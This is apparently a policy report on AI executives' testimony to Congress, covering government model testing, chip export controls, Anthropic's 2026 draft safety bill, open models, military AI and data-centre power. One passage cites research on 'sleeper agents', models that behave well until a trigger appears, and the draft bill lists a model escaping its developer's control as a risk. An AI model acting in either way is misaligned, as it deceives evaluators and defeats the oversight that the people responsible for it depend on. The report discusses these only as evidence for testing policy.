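Clark asked Congress to invest in CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. He wanted it to run non-public evaluations, so that developers could not train their models to do well on them. He did not ask Congress to require that models pass. Anthropic had signed a voluntary testing agreement with NIST in August 2024, and Clark stressed that the company kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". He also cited Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears, as evidence that some risks are difficult to test for. He concluded that the country needed developers it could trust, though the difficulty of testing is at least as good a reason for regulators to rely less on trust.

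### The dispute over chip exports

Amodei told Hawley in July 2023 that AI production had bottlenecks, particularly in chips and chipmaking equipment. Seven weeks later, Dally told the same subcommittee that no nation, "and certainly no company", controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. He said that researchers publish their algorithms and can send software anywhere instantly, and that while American chips might be the most efficient or the easiest to use, developers abroad had other options.

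Dally was right about software, but his argument is weaker for the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Clark told Congress that 90% of the world's leading-edge chips came from outside the United States, and Amodei had named TSMC in Taiwan as an important manufacturer. So the United States probably cannot control the supply alone, but it can do a great deal with a few allies. Dally's employer, Nvidia, also had an interest in the answer because it sells the chips that the controls restrict. In April 2025, when the government began requiring licences to sell its H20 chip to China, Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion.

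In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the dispute to the rest of the world. The rule gave 18 close allies nearly free access to advanced chips, limited the number that most other countries could buy, and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

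Lisa Su of AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft criticised the rule at the Senate Commerce hearing on 8 May 2025. Su warned that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to other suppliers. Smith said that the country whose technology was most widely adopted by the rest of the world would win the AI race, and that the rule had signalled to some 120 countries that they could not count on American suppliers. He wanted to keep its security standards for data centres but drop the numerical limits. AMD makes chips that compete with Nvidia's, and it had just estimated that restrictions on sales to China would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year. Microsoft sells computing from data centres in many of the countries that faced limits.

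Anthropic had supported the rule a week earlier and suggested changes. It wanted countries with secure data centres to be able to obtain more chips through agreements with the US government. It also wanted the government to reduce the number of chips buyers could get without a licence and spend more on enforcement. Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so the controls cost it little directly, and they hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. Anthropic had described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packing them with live lobsters, accounts that Nvidia mocked as "tall tales".

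The two sides were partly arguing about different buyers. Su and Smith made a good case that American companies would lose customers and influence if the US limited sales to friendly countries. Clark was concerned about China, and a government can block sales there while selling freely to India or Poland. The two questions are connected because chips sold to a friendly country can be smuggled on to China. If inspectors cannot keep track of chips after a sale, limits on the number sold are a crude substitute for tracking, so enforcement staff and location checks are more useful than either side's general claims about who will win the race.

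The Trump administration announced the diffusion rule's withdrawal within a week of the Commerce hearing. That summer it also reversed itself and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly (Chhabra 2025). Six days later President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, in return for a 25% share of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case.

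Anthropic's position on chip exports had therefore weakened. In April, the security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch told the House Select Committee that China was acquiring advanced American AI technology through "both legal and illicit channels" (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026).

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic. It restricted foreign access to the company's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and even Anthropic's foreign employees would have had to stop using them, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic temporarily took the models offline for everyone. Clark had asked for limits on exporting weights, which would prevent foreign users from getting copies of a model, but the June order went further and limited who could use the models.

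### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that would give governments the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It then turned the framework into a draft federal bill and showed the bill privately to congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

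Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

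| | Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | During training and before release, with outside and government experts | Periodic assessments by private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| After a bad result | The developer may not release the model | The evaluator reports any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours |
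| Power to block | Comes from the requirement to pass | A federal court decides, if the department asks it to |
| Changing the standards | Regulators replace tests that do not work | Congress has to pass a new law |

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody knows of anyone planning to do so. Under Amodei's 2023 proposal, the model would fail and stay unreleased. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explained that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and have to consider how an order might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from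 leaving the model available.

The evaluators would also have been weaker than the testers Amodei had described to Blumenthal. They could have certified themselves, and the companies they assessed could have paid them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, would also have overridden those laws, but it sets standards for evaluators. According to LawAI, the Act came out of months of negotiation between Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on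 company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. The June order had shown how suddenly the executive branch could act against one company, and a court can protect a developer from an arbitrary decision. But Congress could let companies appeal quickly to a court and still require them to pass tests first.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.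 He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. It may not have changed since the June framework, but in 2023 he had asked Congress to keep a model off the market until it passed safety tests.

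## Public support for open models, military AI, chips and electricity

Other executives asked Congress for money, customers or permits. In 2023 Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for public computing resources for researchers, while Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Shyam Sankar of Palantir asked for the military to buy and use more AI. In 2025 four executives asked the Senate Commerce Committee for help with chips, power, permits and skilled workers. The government has granted more of these requests than of the earlier requests for licences and compulsory tests.

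### Delangue's case for openness

On 22 June 2023, Delangue told the House Science Committee that open science and open-source software were "extremely aligned with American values and interests". He said companies had built their closed models on openly shared work, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, in an open paper, and American developers had given away programming tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. He thought the American lead in AI was shrinking because the field had become less open.

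Delangue also argued that openness helps small companies compete, because they can adapt an existing model without paying to train one. His platform served 15,000 small companies and other organisations, which had shared more than 200,000 models, 5,000 of them in the previous week. Marble cutters used AI to identify materials, and print shops used it to design T-shirts. He told Representative Ted Lieu that a bank's chatbot did not need to explain the meaning of life, so a small specialised model could do the job more cheaply than a large one.

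Hugging Face has a financial interest in people sharing models, because its business depends on the site where they do so. Shahin Farshchi, an investor who testified beside Delangue, had one too, because his firm, Lux Capital, had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. But his evidence supports the point about competition. He said the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train, and that Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investors' computing services.

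Delangue (2023) argued in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* that outsiders can find and fix safety problems only in systems they can examine. As an example, he cited University of Maryland researchers who had used OPT, an open model from Meta, to develop a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that lets software recognise its text. He also cited a Stanford study of how well AI developers complied with the European Union's proposed AI Act. BigScience, a project in which Hugging Face took part, scored above 75%, while several companies, including Anthropic, scored below 25%. The study mostly assessed what developers disclosed, so open projects had an advantage, and a high score did not mean that a model was hard to misuse.

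He wanted detailed documentation for every AI system, open or closed. Hugging Face's usual format is the model card, which describes what a model is for, how its developers trained it and where it fails. Datasheets do the same for training data. Writing these documents makes developers consider risks they might otherwise overlook, and gives reviewers a record to check.

Delangue wanted developers to control access to their models instead of releasing everything to everyone at once. They could release a model in stages, or approve each person who wanted to download a sensitive one. Moderators could deal with harmful material on the site, and licences could forbid particular uses. He called this combination "ethical openness". Like Montgomery, he wanted regulators to focus on risky uses of AI.

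He wanted Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, which Amodei also supported, and small companies doing research in the public interest. He also asked for more money for NIST so that it could adapt its general guidance on AI risk to particular systems such as language models. The government granted part of this within about a year. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the research resource in January 2024, and NIST published guidance on generative AI that July.

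### Misuse and copying

At Delangue's hearing, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, argued against releasing the most powerful models. He wanted developers to red-team the largest models before publishing them, because nobody could take them back afterwards. Amodei, who testified a month later, shared the concern that people could repurpose open models to do harm.

Delangue replied to Matheny that secrecy slowed the United States more than China, which addresses competition but not misuse. He answered the misuse concern better in his written testimony, where he argued that people can misuse any system, so closed models need safeguards too. But he also conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and his safeguards work best on people willing to follow the rules. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days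 someone had put it on the open internet. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned* mentions a letter about the risk of LLaMA's misuse.

Matheny and Delangue disagreed mainly about very large models. Matheny was worried about these and suggested that companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Delangue expected most businesses to use small, specialised models, which would fall far below that level. Congress could have required tests for the few largest models without affecting most of the models Hugging Face hosts.

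Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, asked how America could lead if its competitors copied open work. Delangue answered that open research had created America's lead. Lieu accepted this for research papers but did not see how companies would make money if they also gave away their products.

By 2026 American companies were using open models from China. In April, two House committees began an investigation by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in late July they wrote to DoorDash. Airbnb and Anysphere had discussed their "evaluation and use" of Chinese models with the committees, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, but they support Delangue's view that businesses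 want open models, and suggest that some will use Chinese ones if American developers do not offer good alternatives. They also support Lieu's doubt that openness alone keeps a country ahead.

### Wang on military data and testing

At the House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in July 2023, Wang asked for more spending, better use of data, testing, new flagship projects and AI training for military staff.

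He spoke most about data. He said American military hardware produced more than 22 terabytes a day, most of which was wasted because people overwrote the hard drives or left them in closets. He wanted every programme to send its data to a central repository, which Congress had already told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to create. Workers would then label the data, for example by marking the vehicles in an image, so that developers could train models on it.

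Wang said military data could give the United States an "insurmountable" advantage over China. The data is valuable because it records things a model cannot learn from the public internet, such as how equipment behaves in combat. Its volume alone does not show such an advantage, since one large commercial hard drive can hold 22 terabytes. Klon Kitchen, another witness, agreed that well-organised military data would matter most in combat, and expected artificially generated data to be only a supplement.

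Wang wanted the Pentagon to test every AI system it bought against its own ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, who also testified, thought the principles were still too abstract and that staff needed training to apply them to their work. She also said that standard evaluations could make buying faster. Kitchen warned against waiting for perfect safeguards and told the members to manage the risks, because they would not be able to eliminate them.

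Scale AI sold data labelling to the military and was building a platform to evaluate language models, so two of Wang's main requests would have increased demand for its services. This business gave him useful experience, but also a reason to make the need sound urgent.

Wang said China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government, and gave the same multiple for military AI. He also said that the Chinese military spent 1 to 2% of its budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2%. China's share would be ten times larger, but its official defence budget was about a quarter of America's, so it would be spending about 2.5 times as much. The defence figures in his written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee give a ratio of about two. China publishes no reliable total for this spending, so any of these multiples could be wrong.

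Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, pointed out that the comparison left out America's private investment. Wang agreed that this was "an incredible sum" but said military uses needed their own funding. He told another member that commercial models had been trained on almost no military data and would do poorly on military problems without it.

Wang again argued for staying ahead of China when he addressed the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*). Two months later Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired him.

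### Sankar on budgets and buying software

Three months before Wang testified, Sankar (2023) wrote in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* that he had visited Ukraine in February 2023 and seen its forces adopt new software in days or weeks. He added that American forces could take years, partly because the Pentagon had designed its contracts for buying hardware.

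His main proposal was a method he called "field-to-learn". The military would give an AI tool to a small group of users early, improve it as they found faults, and then extend it to larger groups. He modeled the method on Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage.

He also asked the Pentagon to buy commercial software more often instead of building its own, and to simplify the "authority to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. A start-up can wait months for this approval, a delay that an established contractor can more easily withstand.

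At the hearing, Sankar asked for at least 5% of the defence budget to go to capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". The budget was a little over $800 billion, so 5% would have been about $40 billion a year. He also asked for a tenth of a percent, or about $800 million, to let the military use leading language models on its secret networks, which he said it could not yet do. He could give the insurer AIG more advanced AI than he could give the Army, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

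The other witnesses were less sure that the military was ready. Josh Lospinoso, head of the defence software company Shift5, said most major weapons systems were not ready for AI because they could not collect and share good data. Matheny said cleaning and organising data had been the hard part of Maven. Sankar urged senators not to wait for a perfect data system, because using AI had revealed how bad the data was. He was less optimistic in his written testimony, where he said many parts of the Pentagon needed a "significant overhaul" of their data systems before they could use more advanced AI.

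Early use makes most sense for tasks such as searching documents, where a person can easily catch a mistake. It is riskier for choosing targets. Sankar himself told the senators that AI models could seem magical in familiar conditions and become "moronic" just outside them. He wanted red teams to find those limits, but learning from users in the field will reveal some of them only after something has gone wrong.

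Palantir stood to benefit from these requests. It supplied Army Vantage, the data platform Sankar cited as an example, and making commercial software easier to buy would help it compete with older defence contractors. In May 2024 the company won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Before that increase, Sankar (2024), in *Statement by Shyam Sankar*, had told the House Armed Services Committee that the country was "long past debating" whether such technology was essential.

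The military has since granted much of what Sankar asked for. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic began offering Claude on a network cleared for secret information, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1% of the total. Sankar's 5% referred to a different category, but the request suggests that spending remained well below what he wanted. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, which both he and Wang had wanted to strengthen, reported to the subcommittee where Wang had testified. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) explained how the office was equipping the forces that have the most demanding missions.

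### What the companies wanted in May 2025

The Senate Commerce hearing on 8 May 2025 covered AI's physical infrastructure as well as its regulation. Lisa Su's company, AMD, relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its most advanced chips. TSMC had raised its planned Arizona investment to $165 billion that March, and in April AMD had said it would have one of its server processors made there. Su asked for more manufacturing in the United States, more skilled engineers, and open systems that let customers combine hardware and software from different suppliers. Open systems would also help AMD compete with Nvidia, whose software ties many developers to its chips.

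At the end of 2024, Michael Intrator's company, CoreWeave, had about 360 megawatts of power in operation at its data centres and contracts for about 1,300. It could not earn money from the rest until the sites had electricity. Intrator asked for faster permits, more energy and stable policy, because companies commit money to these projects years before earning income from them.

Brad Smith of Microsoft had the longest list of requests. His company planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in that financial year, more than half of it in the United States. He warned of a shortage of skilled tradespeople and estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians over a decade. He also wanted more federal money for basic research, easier access to government data for training AI, and programmes to teach people to use AI at work. He thought a country gains most from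 a technology like AI when its whole economy adopts it.

Altman said electricity would eventually be the limit on AI, at the same hearing where he opposed prior approval and a patchwork of state laws. He said machines would make chips ever more cheaply, but "an electron is an electron", so the cost of AI would move towards the cost of energy. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years, with its first site in Abilene, Texas.

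### From a planned data centre to a powered one

A company can have the money and the chips and still wait years for electricity. The usual steps are:

1. The company chooses a site and applies for state and local permits. Smith said these typically took six to nine months.
2. If construction would fill in protected wetlands, the company also needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Smith called this the biggest permitting problem, and said it often took 18 to 24 months.
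3. The company asks the local utility for power. Engineers study whether the power stations and lines can carry the extra load, and list any upgrades.
4. The company and the utility settle who pays. The utility then orders equipment and builds the lines and substation. A large transformer alone can take more than two years to arrive.
5. Electricians connect the site, and the utility tests the connection and turns on the power.

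Many of these steps overlap, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. If the wetlands permit takes two years and the transformer takes three, a faster permit does not bring the opening forward. Permit reform is therefore most useful when the government also deals with grid connections and equipment shortages.

### Objections, and what the government granted

Senators questioned who would pay to power data centres. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, supported the plan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, but worried about his constituents' electricity bills. If a utility upgrades the grid for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for part of it. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates high enough to cover its own power costs. A month later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to protect households from the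 cost of powering data centres, so the concern had support in both parties.

Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, challenged the Trump administration's cuts to research by asking whether its cost-cutting team, DOGE, would have cancelled the project that created the internet. Six days before the hearing, the White House had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, the opposite of what Smith wanted.

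| Request | What the government did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More chip factories | Congress raised the tax credit for building them from 25% to 35% | July 2025 |
| Faster permits | President Trump ordered agencies to speed up reviews of large data centres and make federal land available | July 2025 |
| Faster grid connections | The energy secretary asked federal regulators to write rules for connecting large users | October 2025 |
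| Access to public data | The Genesis Mission order set up a programme to train AI on federal scientific data | November 2025 |
| Research funding | Congress gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion, rejecting most of the proposed cut | January 2026 |
| Easier wetlands permits | The Army Corps named data centres in a general permit for commercial building | March 2026 |

Some of these measures gave the companies less than they wanted. The wetlands permit covers only projects that destroy up to half an acre, and it already applied to commercial buildings. Congress prevented a deep cut to the research budget, but the budget still fell slightly, and Smith had requested an increase. The chip credit was a larger gain because it pays for over a third of a factory's qualifying costs, but under the 2025 law construction must begin by the end of 2026.
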